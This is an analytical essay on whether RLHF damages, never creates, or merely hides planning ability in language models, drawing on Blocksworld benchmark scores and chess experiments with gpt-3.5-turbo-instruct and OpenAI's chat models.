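# Whether RLHF Erodes Planning Ability in Language Models or Fails to Create It

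## The claim and the terms it depends on

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The chat models of 2022 and 2023 were often poor at planning, meaning choosing present steps to serve a later goal, and researchers disagree about why. RLHF may have damaged an ability the models had learned from text, or the models may never have had it. The ability may also have survived, but ordinary prompts do not bring it out.

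The question came up in this form in September 2023, after OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of taking turns in a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess far better than the GPT models he had tried before. He had earlier announced that GPT could not play chess, but now wrote that this "was just the RLHF'd chat models". If one company's models play well without the chat training and badly with it, the chat training seems to be the cause.

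Four days later Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, responded to the chess claims without naming anyone. His students had tried the new model on planning. In a post reproduced on the blog New Savanna, he concluded that RLHF had not destroyed GPT-3.5's planning, because the model "apparently had none to begin with". The text of the post gives no scores.

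Both statements could be true, since chess and the students' test may not require the same ability. But neither side tested a model from before the tuning, so they could also both be wrong.

### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model sees trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. The result is a base model, which Lambert (2026) calls "a glorified autocomplete" in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact, but only the tuned one treated the words as a question.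 A base model can likewise fail a planning test because it continues the prompt instead of answering it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect example prompts with the responses they want and train the model to predict those responses token by token. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, used roughly ten thousand examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million two years later.

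In RLHF, the next stage, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would pick. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. In both methods, raters can judge a plan without executing it, so if they prefer a tidy plan with an illegal step to a clumsy plan that works, the training favours the illegal one.

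In the latest stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program sets the reward by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running tests on a piece of code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert traces the name to the Tülu 3 work of 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made it popular in 2025. Not every model goes through all of these stages, and InstructGPT's training ended with RLHF. The 2023 debate was about preference training, and the large gains from checkable rewards since then do not show whether preference training did harm.

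### Three things called planning

In the study of automated planning, the word "plan" has a strict sense. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds. In the paper's version of the task, any valid plan counts, even an inefficient one, and a program can check validity step by step.

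Blocksworld, a puzzle domain in which a solver restacks blocks by legal moves, gives a small example. Block C sits on block A, and block B sits alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only a block with nothing on top of it may move. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. After the first move, putting A on B would achieve half of the goal at once, but B could not then go onto C until A came off again. The solver therefore has to consider the third move when choosing the second.

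In his September 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati distinguishes knowing about a domain (what the actions are, what each requires and changes) from assembling that knowledge into an executable plan. He argues that language models are good at the first, and that many papers reporting planning ability have mistaken it for the second. For example, a model's "wedding plan" seems convincing because no one checks whether it can be executed.

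Lookahead in a game means imagining the opponent's reply to a move and letting that reply affect the choice of move. For example, a player may leave a pawn alone after seeing that if their rook takes it, a bishop will take the rook. Good moves do not prove lookahead, since a player who has seen thousands of similar positions may simply recognise the right move. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, remarks that even making legal moves requires thinking at least a move ahead, because a player may not leave the king open to capture, but later says that the model does no lookahead and only predicts the next word. Slatton noticed that in the games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lost, the model failed to avoid bad moves but could predict the replies that punished them, at least once the bad moves had been played. He guessed that adding a little search would make the model stronger.

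A third use of the word concerns what goes on inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. Anthropic gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, a news account of the research, activity for "rabbit" was already present before the model wrote the second line, although it writes one token at a time and might not have found the rhyme until the end of the line. One of the researchers gives a smaller example in the comments to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A" it must already represent a next word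 that starts with a vowel.

A network can represent a rhyme half a line before writing it and still fail at stacking blocks. It can also play strong chess by recognizing patterns, without being able to compare two lines of play. Evidence about one kind of planning therefore supports a claim about another only if there is an argument connecting them, and nobody supplied one in September 2023. The games were evidence about lookahead, if they were evidence about planning at all, while Kambhampati was using the strict notion of planning.

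He also requires more than correct answers. In the column he acknowledges that GPT-4 solved 30% of the Blocks World problems his group set, but he doesn't accept this as evidence of planning, because the score collapsed once the group disguised the names of the actions and objects. He takes that as a sign of "approximate retrieval" from training text. By this standard, a model could produce a fair number of valid plans and still have no planning ability, so some of the disagreement over whether GPT-3.5 "had none" is about what counts as planning ability.

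### Absent, lost, hidden

When a tuned model fails a planning test, the ability may be *absent*, meaning that the base model never had it. Failure of the base model under good prompts and over many attempts would favour this explanation, and more so if later training did not help either. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports that standard post-training (all training after pretraining) brought no significant improvement to Youtu-LLM-2B-Base, a small base model. The researchers concluded that post-training alone was not enough to teach it to plan. They saw the same failure in other standard models, but could not test their own remedy, an extra phase of training before post-training, on those models for comparison. This is moderate evidence at best, since a different training recipe might have worked.

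The ability is *lost* if the base model had it and training destroyed it. Showing this takes matched checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved just before and just after a single training stage. The earlier version would have to solve problems that the later one cannot solve under any prompt tried, however many times it is sampled. The loss would still be in doubt if a few new training examples quickly restored the skill, since a model could hardly relearn it from so few examples if no trace of it remained.

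A *hidden* ability is still there, but the prompt does not bring it out. Success after changing only the prompt, with the model's weights untouched, favours this explanation. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued in 2023 that ChatGPT, then famous for illegal moves, could play chess when correctly prompted. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports a similar finding by the blogger Dynomight, who blamed the chat format for much of the bad play and got GPT-4o to play better by reworking the prompt. A lost ability and a hidden one look the same on a single ordinary prompt. Telling them apart requires elicitation, which means finding the prompt, examples, sampling or light training that makes a model show what it can do.

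Training can also add to what a model does. It may *create* an ability, or it may *sharpen* one, so that the model more often gives an answer the base model already gave occasionally. Lambert holds that base models have set the limit on ability and that post-training has served to reach it, but he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning elicits more of what is there or teaches something new. The evidence on planning alone does not settle the question. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) notes that tests of models trained without reinforcement learning gave negative results, while OpenAI's o1 solves such problems, and that the mechanism is unclear. If a tuned model solved problems that its own base model never solves, over many prompts and samples, that would suggest training created the ability.

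*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares internal planning in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on 13 tasks where the tuned version planned. The tuned version solved all 13. The base version solved 7, and in many of those cases it planned too. The sample is small, and selecting tasks by the tuned version's behaviour probably exaggerates the gap. Still, the base version's partial success points to sharpening, because an ability that tuning had created from nothing would not appear in the base model at all.

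### Counting rare successes

"Now and then" needs a number, and the usual one is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. If the samples are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

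pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model gets a problem right 1% of the time, a single sample will almost certainly be wrong. With 256 samples, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.99^256, or about 0.076, so the chance of at least one correct answer is about 92%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average of this chance over its problems.

If training raises p on this problem from 1% to 60%, the one-sample score increases sixtyfold, while pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. This pattern indicates sharpening. If the base model's p had been zero, its pass@k would have been zero for every k, and the trained model's 60% would reflect a new ability.

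A finite number of samples cannot show that p is zero. A model that is right once in ten thousand attempts will fail all 256 samples about 97% of the time. With enough samples, a model can also succeed by luck, so a high pass@k is meaningful only when compared with what random guessing would achieve. For example, if a six-move puzzle has three legal moves at each step and a single solution, random play has a 1 in 729 chance of solving it per attempt, but about a 30% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

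A 1% success rate also may not count as an ability. A user who asks once gets a wrong plan 99 times out of 100, and one who samples hundreds of plans needs a checker to find a correct one. Kambhampati's column recommends having the language model propose plans and an external program verify them, and he declines to call the model's part planning. But the difference between 1% and zero matters a great deal in deciding whether training destroyed an ability or the model never had one.

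### Why the 2023 comparison could not isolate RLHF

The chess argument depended on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct not having had the training suspected of eroding planning ability, but it was not a base model. "Completion" describes an interface in which the user supplies text and the model continues it, not how the model was trained. Slatton at first called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "the pure completion model" and later in the thread referred to "base/instruct models", as though the two were the same kind. Carlini, writing the same week, correctly called it instruction-tuned.

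Before releasing the model, OpenAI described it in *GPT-4 API general availability* as "an InstructGPT-style model, trained similarly to text-davinci-003", and listed two other models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, as the new base models. Scale AI, which helped supply the feedback for text-davinci-003, describes that older model in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* as a true RLHF model, with a reward model trained on human ratings. If "similarly" includes the reinforcement learning, then the model that played chess well had also been through RLHF, and the presence of RLHF alone cannot explain why the chat models played worse.

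That is likely, but not certain. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI gave no details about the new model beyond the reference to its predecessors, and outsiders had guessed wrong about this family of models before. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects one such mistake. For months, its author and many others had attributed text-davinci-002's odd behavior to RLHF, but OpenAI had made that model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score.

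Kambhampati's reply has the same weakness. His students tested the same tuned model, which we would expect to fail whether the ability was absent, lost or hidden. With the words "to begin with", he makes a claim about the base model, which they did not test. He had other grounds for the claim, including his group's earlier experiments and his view that nothing in language model training would produce principled reasoning, but the September test added little to them.

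A better comparison would have tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against its own base model and versions saved after each stage of tuning. OpenAI's announcement does not identify the base model. Researchers can probably no longer test gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct itself either, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled it, along with davinci-002 and babbage-002, for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

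## Block-stacking tests of GPT-3, its tuned versions and GPT-4

Kambhampati's group had been testing OpenAI's models on block-stacking puzzles for over a year when he wrote that GPT-3.5 had no planning ability to lose. Those experiments are the main evidence for his side of the argument. They cover a base model, several tuned models and GPT-4 on the same set of problems. Later reasoning models do far better on such puzzles, but these were the scores available when the question about RLHF came up.

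### How the test works

A solver in Blocksworld can take four actions: pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put a block down on the table, or stack a block on another block. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the solver can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To stack A on B, for example, the solver must be holding A, and B must be clear, with nothing on top of it. Afterwards A is on B, the solver's hand is empty, and B is no longer clear.

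*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) turned this puzzle and others into a benchmark for language models. Each prompt begins with the rules in ordinary English, so a model doesn't need to know Blocksworld beforehand. A "one-shot" prompt then gives one solved example, with its starting arrangement, goal and a valid plan. The prompt ends with a new starting arrangement and goal, and the model has to write the plan. A program translates the answer into formal actions, and a validator checks them one by one.

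In one problem that the researchers print in full, the goal was to put an orange block on a red one. Their planning software did this in four actions. GPT-4 took six because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. It still passed, since any valid plan counts.

The three-block problem from the previous section shows how a plan can fail. Block C sits on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is to put A on B and B on C.

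| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Put down C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B (illegal, since A is on it) |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C |

Both plans contain the same six actions in a different order, so someone skimming them could easily miss the difference. If the invalid plan had stopped at step 4, all its actions would have been legal, but it would still have failed because B would not be on C.

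### The scores

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. They took one answer per problem at temperature 0, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. The table shows how many problems each model solved with a one-shot prompt in English. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the names of the actions and facts with misleading words or random strings.

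| Model, as the paper labels it | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 6 (1%) | 0 | 1 |
| Instruct-GPT3 (text-davinci-002) | 41 (7%) | 14 | 5 |
| Instruct-GPT3.5 | 54 (9%) | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 37 (6%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 (34%) | 26 | 12 |

The researchers also gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, with ordinary names, and 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan. In a second domain, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems and no other model solved more than six. BLOOM, an open model not made by OpenAI, solved 4 of 250 ordinary Blocksworld problems and none of 50 with misleading names.

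GPT-4's failed plans often lacked a necessary action, not just the right order. Valmeekam and colleagues rescored its Blocksworld plans under much looser rules. Any action was possible at any time, and no action made anything false. The invalid plan above would pass that test, since it has the right actions in the wrong order. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed. A plan fails under those rules only if it lacks an action needed to produce part of the goal.

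The group then prepared 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, separate from the 600 in the test, and fine-tuned davinci on 80% of them, keeping the rest for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600, or about 20%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had a limited effect. That seems a little harsh, as the score had risen from 6 to 122 and was more than twice that of any GPT-3.5 model in the table.

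### Retrieval or planning

Kambhampati attributes GPT-4's correct plans to approximate retrieval. His Communications of the ACM column illustrates the idea with a well-known interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned something about the candidate's reasoning, but interviewers now mostly learn whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model has read far more such lists than any candidate. On this account, GPT-4 writes text that resembles the plans in its training data, and some of it happens to be valid.

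The disguised problems were meant to test this. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty became "harmony". The prompt still stated all the rules, and renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, which works only from preconditions and effects. If GPT-4 worked in the same way, its score should have stayed about the same. It fell from 206 to 26 with misleading names and to 12 with random ones. Without a solved example in the prompt, it fell from 210 to 1 and 0, respectively.

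Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. On ordinary problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. On problems with misleading names, GPT-4's plans gave no help (16.1 steps). The misleading names therefore removed the useful parts of GPT-4's plans as well as introducing small errors.

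The best reply is that renaming makes the problem harder to understand as well as harder to recall. Before planning anything, the solver has to learn that "attack" lifts a block and requires "harmony", and then ignore the usual meanings of those words. People might also do much worse on the renamed problems, but the 78% human score is for ordinary names, so it can't be used to check this.

Some of the group's own results support this reply. When they wrote the ordinary problems in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read, GPT-4's one-shot score fell from 206 to 75, even though the names kept their normal meanings. The change in presentation alone therefore eliminated nearly two-thirds of GPT-4's successes, although the disguise eliminated more.

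The prompt also affected the scores. The group tried a chain-of-thought prompt, in which the solved example also explains each step, here by giving the state before and after every action. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the hope behind such prompts as teaching the model an algorithm by example. This prompt barely helped GPT-4 on ordinary problems (214 instead of 206), but it raised the score from 26 to 54 on problems with misleading names. The 2023 paper treats that as no significant improvement. The score is still low, but it doubled without any change to the model.

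GPT-4 did worse with random strings than with misleading words, which suggests that false meanings weren't the main obstacle. The evidence is weak, though, because random strings are hard to read for other reasons. A better check would use another PlanBench task, in which the model has to work out what state a given series of actions leads to. If GPT-4 could do that reliably with disguised names and still couldn't write a plan, the problem would not be reading the names.

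The renaming results show that GPT-4 had no method that worked equally well on every set of rules. They are weaker evidence that it did no planning on the ordinary problems, since a solver might plan only in familiar terms.

ChatGPT scored zero on the disguised problems, answering for most of them that the problem could not be solved. text-davinci-002, an earlier tuned model, solved 14 of the misleading ones from the same kind of prompt. Chat training may have made ChatGPT more likely to call a strange question unsolvable, which could hide some planning ability. Telling ChatGPT that every problem had a solution would have been an easy way to test this.

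### The case for "absent"

These scores support the view that the models had no planning ability for RLHF to damage. The base model solved 1% of the problems, and every tuned model solved more. Even training davinci on the puzzle itself raised its score only to 20%. Where a model did succeed, changing the names in the problems eliminated most of that success.

For davinci, this argument is fairly good. An earlier study by the same group makes it less likely that davinci failed because, as a base model, it didn't treat the prompt as a task. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) tested davinci on several easier tasks. In one, the prompt gave a solved problem and then the same problem with the parts of the goal in a different order, so that copying the plan was enough. davinci got 387 of 500 right, and text-davinci-002 got 384. On problems that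 needed a new plan, davinci got 3 of 500. It could evidently follow the format and write legal actions when the prompt contained the answer.

The objection is stronger for BLOOM, which passed the copying test only 21 times in 100, so its low planning scores may partly reflect trouble with the prompt. davinci also did poorly at copying when the example stated only part of the goal and the new problem stated all of it, succeeding in 110 of 500 cases, against 301 for text-davinci-002.

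Even so, the test is nearly useless for detecting loss because the base model, davinci, scored only 1%. Even if preference training had wiped out everything davinci knew about stacking blocks, its score could have fallen by six problems at most. To see whether training destroys an ability, researchers need a base model that already has a fair amount of it, or problems easy enough for the base model to solve many of them.

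Another weakness is that the experiment collected only one answer per problem. A model's most probable answer may be wrong even when some of its other answers would be right. The experiment doesn't measure davinci's pass@k, which could have been about 1% or well above it.

A wrong first answer from GPT-4 doesn't always mean it can't solve the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, had the validator point out the errors, and let it try again up to 15 times. It solved 41, after fewer than four rounds on average. When the problems used misleading names, it solved only 5 of 50. These retries aren't independent samples, because the feedback contains information about the problem.

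davinci also had only one kind of prompt, a single solved example in English. ChatGPT's results suggest how much that can matter, since it solved 37 problems with an example and 8 without. The choice of example matters too. When the researchers took problems that one of the Instruct models had solved and put a different example in the prompt, accuracy dropped. They saw this as a sign of pattern matching, and it may well be one. It also means that davinci's six correct answers are a result for one way of asking, and that several examples, or better ones, might have produced more.

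The fine-tuning result could support either side, because the 800 solved problems may have taught davinci something new or brought out something it already had. Kambhampati offers a third reading in his column, that fine-tuning turns planning into retrieval from memory, so a higher score wouldn't show that the model can plan. The test problems were new to the model, so it can't simply have memorised the answers, though puzzles with three to five blocks resemble each other. A score on disguised problems would also have helped, but the paper's tables don't include one for the fine-tuned model.

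### Which model came from which

The models in the table don't all come from the same base model. Although the table lists GPT-3 first, then the Instruct versions, then ChatGPT, these aren't successive stages in the training of one model, so their scores can't show whether tuning lowered performance.

davinci is the original GPT-3. The page for its later replacement, OpenAI's *davinci-002*, counts davinci among the company's GPT-3 base models. (The names are confusing. davinci-002 is a different model from text-davinci-002, which Scale AI also calls "davinci-002" for short.)

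The paper labels text-davinci-002 "Instruct-GPT3", which suggests a tuned version of davinci. However, *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing OpenAI's own index of its models, says it was based on code-davinci-002, a model for completing code. Both models belong to the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI described as trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022). The mistaken label is understandable because OpenAI did not announce GPT-3.5 until it launched ChatGPT, months after the group began its tests.

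The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 had only supervised fine-tuning, while its successor, text-davinci-003, went through RLHF. OpenAI also used RLHF to make ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 is also a chat model tuned with RLHF, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023).

The pretraining therefore changed between davinci, which produced 6 correct plans, and text-davinci-002, which produced 41, and so did the supervised fine-tuning, but neither change is RLHF. The proper baseline for text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002, whose score is not in the table. Without that score, we can't tell whether tuning did harm, as it would have if code-davinci-002 could solve 100 of the problems, or helped, as it would have if code-davinci-002 could solve 10.

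The closest test of RLHF may be the comparison between text-davinci-002 and "Instruct-GPT3.5". The paper doesn't say which OpenAI model "Instruct-GPT3.5" is, but it is most likely text-davinci-003. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* describes text-davinci-003 as building on text-davinci-002, though that may mean only that OpenAI improved the training recipe, not that it trained the same weights further. If the two are the same model before and after RLHF, its score rose from 41 to 54 with ordinary names and fell from 14 to 4 with misleading ones. That would be no sign of serious damage on the standard task, but a hint of some on the disguised one.

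GPT-4 solved a third of the ordinary problems after RLHF, so preference training doesn't reduce every model to davinci's level. The group tested only the tuned version of GPT-4, so its score before RLHF is unknown. The only pair in the paper that is certainly a model and its direct descendant is davinci before and after fine-tuning on Blocksworld, which involved no preference training.

None of these scores clearly belongs to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model the argument began over in September 2023. Kambhampati's claim about it rests on the social-media post that New Savanna reproduces. "Instruct-GPT3.5" may be this model, since the group revised its paper that November. If so, it solved 54 of 600 problems, the best result of any GPT-3.5 model in the table, and "none" would have to mean that the model retrieved those 54 plans.

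## Chess play in completion and chat models

The original GPT-3 solved so few block-stacking problems that preference training could hardly have lowered its score. Chess is a better test of whether such training erodes planning, because one of OpenAI's models played it well while the company's chat models of the same period did not.

Chess players compare their strength by Elo rating. If one player is rated D points above another, the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point lead therefore predicts an average score of about 0.76. A good club player is rated about 1800.

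### The games of September 2023

Slatton estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess rating at about 1800. The model readily beat Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, at level 4 (roughly 1700) and lost "respectably" at level 5 (roughly 2000). He prompted it with the start of a game record in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for chess games. A PGN record begins with header lines for the event, players, ratings and result, then lists the moves, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". Slatton made the record look like a grandmaster game and let the model continue it.

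Another user, whose results Slatton passed on, ran gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of its about 8,000 moves were legal. Carlini connected the model to the chess site Lichess and saw no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. The closest it came was when a colleague castled kingside, written O-O, and the model continued with "-O", which turned the colleague's move into queenside castling.

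The model still played well in a few dozen games that Carlini took into positions new to the internet, so it was not just reciting games it had seen. A user in Slatton's thread gave away pieces to create chaos, and the model made no illegal moves, although it had made one in an earlier, more normal game. Another user tried Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the back row of pieces before the game starts. The model made an illegal move on move 2, and the user got the same result from several starting positions. This failure resembles GPT-4's collapse on the disguised block-stacking problems and is just as ambiguous. The model may have depended on familiar positions, or it may have failed to take in the unusual starting arrangement.

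The evidence that chat models couldn't play was less carefully gathered. Slatton had hoped to build a bot rated about 1000 from GPT-4. He tried long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looks only one move ahead. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only a game record. Since he changed both the prompt and the model, either change could explain the result. One reply in his thread recommended staying close to a pure list of moves.

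*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already reported that ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt. According to a note added later, the post understates ChatGPT's ability because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reaches 1800 to 2000. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a different model, so the correction assumes that ChatGPT has the same chess ability, which is what the chess argument was supposed to settle.

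Slatton also cites a claim by Boris Power of OpenAI that GPT-4 had an Elo of about 1800. Slatton apparently thought this referred to GPT-4 without its chat training. If he was right, it is the only figure from this period for a model before the tuning that supposedly ruined its chess. The claim comes from a social-media reply, according to which nothing had been published.

### One chat model under many prompts

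*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a study posted on the Alignment Forum, varied the prompt given to a single model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model behind ChatGPT. The researchers used about 6,000 human games from Lichess, about 500 games between versions of Stockfish at different levels, and about 300 games played by gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They cut each game off at a random point and asked the model for the next move.

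The first measure was how often the model's move was illegal. The second, for legal moves only, was regret, which is how much worse the position became, in Stockfish's evaluation, than if Stockfish had chosen the move. If Stockfish's move would have left the player half a pawn ahead and the model's move left them half a pawn behind, the regret is one pawn.

The prompts presented the same moves in two formats. In one, the model had a standing instruction to act as a chess tutor, and a single user message listed every move so far. In the other, the user and the model alternated messages, each containing one move.

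Some small changes to the prompt had large effects. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a great deal. Adding examples of the output format hurt a great deal, which the researchers say they could not have predicted. One of the examples, "aRxd3#", may be partly to blame, because it is incorrect notation (the "a" belongs after the "R"). Asking for play at 2000 Elo made little difference, and neither did telling the model that it was White, even though this was false half the time.

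Among prompts that nearly always produced an answer formatted as a chess move, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was given a PGN record to continue, it made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

The difference in the quality of legal moves was much smaller. With the best prompts, the researchers could not confidently distinguish the chat model's regret from the completion model's. The two may still have differed, because regret varied a lot from move to move. To compare models on the same positions, the researchers also dropped every position where any model had made an illegal move, which removed many of the hard ones. Still, a model that had lost its ability to play chess would be unlikely to choose moves this good.

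A modest rate of illegal moves is enough to make a decent player look very weak. If each move independently has a 0.25% chance of being illegal, a player gets through a 40-move game without an illegal move about 90% of the time. At 5%, this falls to 13%, and at 25% to about one game in 100,000. If an illegal move forfeits the game, a chat model could otherwise play as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and still lose nearly every match. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a post on LessWrong, cites tests by Adam Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves.

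The results for gpt-3.5-turbo were even worse with other ways of presenting the position. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave chat models 1,000 puzzles with a compact text description of the board instead of the game record. In a copy of its March results, *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve*, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 2.3% of the puzzles and gave illegal moves on 68.3%. Puzzles are harder than ordinary positions, so the format can't be the only reason for these results. GPT-4 solved 19.5% of the same puzzles, and GPT-4o, added in May, solved 50.1%. All three are chat models, so chat training doesn't limit every model to gpt-3.5-turbo's level.

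### Fine-tuning the chat model

If gpt-3.5-turbo had the skill and only the prompt kept it from using it, a little training on chess should bring the skill out. The Alignment Forum researchers tested this with best-of-N fine-tuning, in which the model proposes several moves for a position and then trains on the best of them. They fine-tuned the model separately for each prompt.

After fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt made little difference, but the format still mattered. The models fine-tuned on the single list of moves all made illegal moves at similar rates and often chose the same move. Models fine-tuned on alternating messages made more illegal moves. They also chose the same moves as the fine-tuned list models less often than the original model did when given the list prompts without fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that training on the alternating format had failed to activate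 the same chess-playing behaviour.

None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did without extra training. The researchers inferred that either the chat format or the chat training was impairing the model's play under every prompt they tried. This is the best evidence in the chess literature that chat training does lasting damage.

A commenter on the post objected that the fine-tuning may simply have been too weak. More examples, a different learning rate, or more passes through the data might have closed the gap. Best-of-N training is also limited because the model can't learn a good move that it never proposes. The commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small set of added weights, which would make its results a poor guide to what full training could do. He also compared using an unusual chess format to asking GPT-4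 to write in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. A model can perform worse in base64 without having lost any ability. The post's original title made a general claim about fine-tuning, but the post now uses a narrower title that this commenter proposed.

A second report, from a discussion on Dynomight's blog, suggests the opposite. A reader linked to a tweet about fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess, which Dynomight took to mean that 100 examples raised the chat version to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If that is right, such a quick recovery is strong evidence against a loss of ability. But this is one person's interpretation of a tweet, and it may refer to playing strength, on which the Alignment Forum study had found little difference anyway.

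The comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also didn't control for the prompt header. The completion model's prompt had a full header naming Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, with their ratings and a result in which the model's side won, while the chat model's game records had no header. Carlini thought that the names and ratings in his own header made little difference, but he didn't test it. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the two models also differ in their tuning data, not only in their format. Both had probably been through RLHF, so preference training itself is not the obvious explanation for the difference in their play.

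### Dynomight's two comparisons

In November 2024 Dynomight set 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest difficulty setting. Nearly all played badly, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the one clear exception. Dataconomy reports that llama-3.2-3b, a small open model, lost all 50 of its games, and that llama-3.1-70b and its instruction-tuned version were only slightly better. If large base models generally learned chess from text and tuning then ruined it, the open base models should have played well and only their tuned versions badly.

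The two versions of llama-3.1-70b are the closest this work comes to comparing a model before and after tuning. But the base version already loses to the weakest Stockfish, so the results can't show much decline after tuning. Davinci has the same problem in Blocksworld.

The open base models may also have been tested unfairly. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) says that every model received the same query, and a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that it was written as an instruction. A plain game record would have suited a base model better. The commenter wondered whether the base models would improve with one, which would help isolate the effect of RLHF. The weak results are therefore less informative about open base models than they seem.

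Dynomight initially offered four explanations. Instruction tuning might destroy the chess ability of large base models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess, the models' architectures might differ in an important way, or different kinds of training data might compete. A week later, Dynomight examined the prompt more closely in a follow-up. According to Willison, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and two changes accounted for most of the improvement.

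One was to include three examples of game records with valid moves as answers. The other was to have GPT-4o repeat all the moves so far before giving its own. Willison describes the repetition as a way for the model to rebuild its sense of the board. A simpler effect is that the repetition puts a PGN game record inside the chat. Once the model has written out "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", it has to continue that record with the next move, which is the completion model's task.

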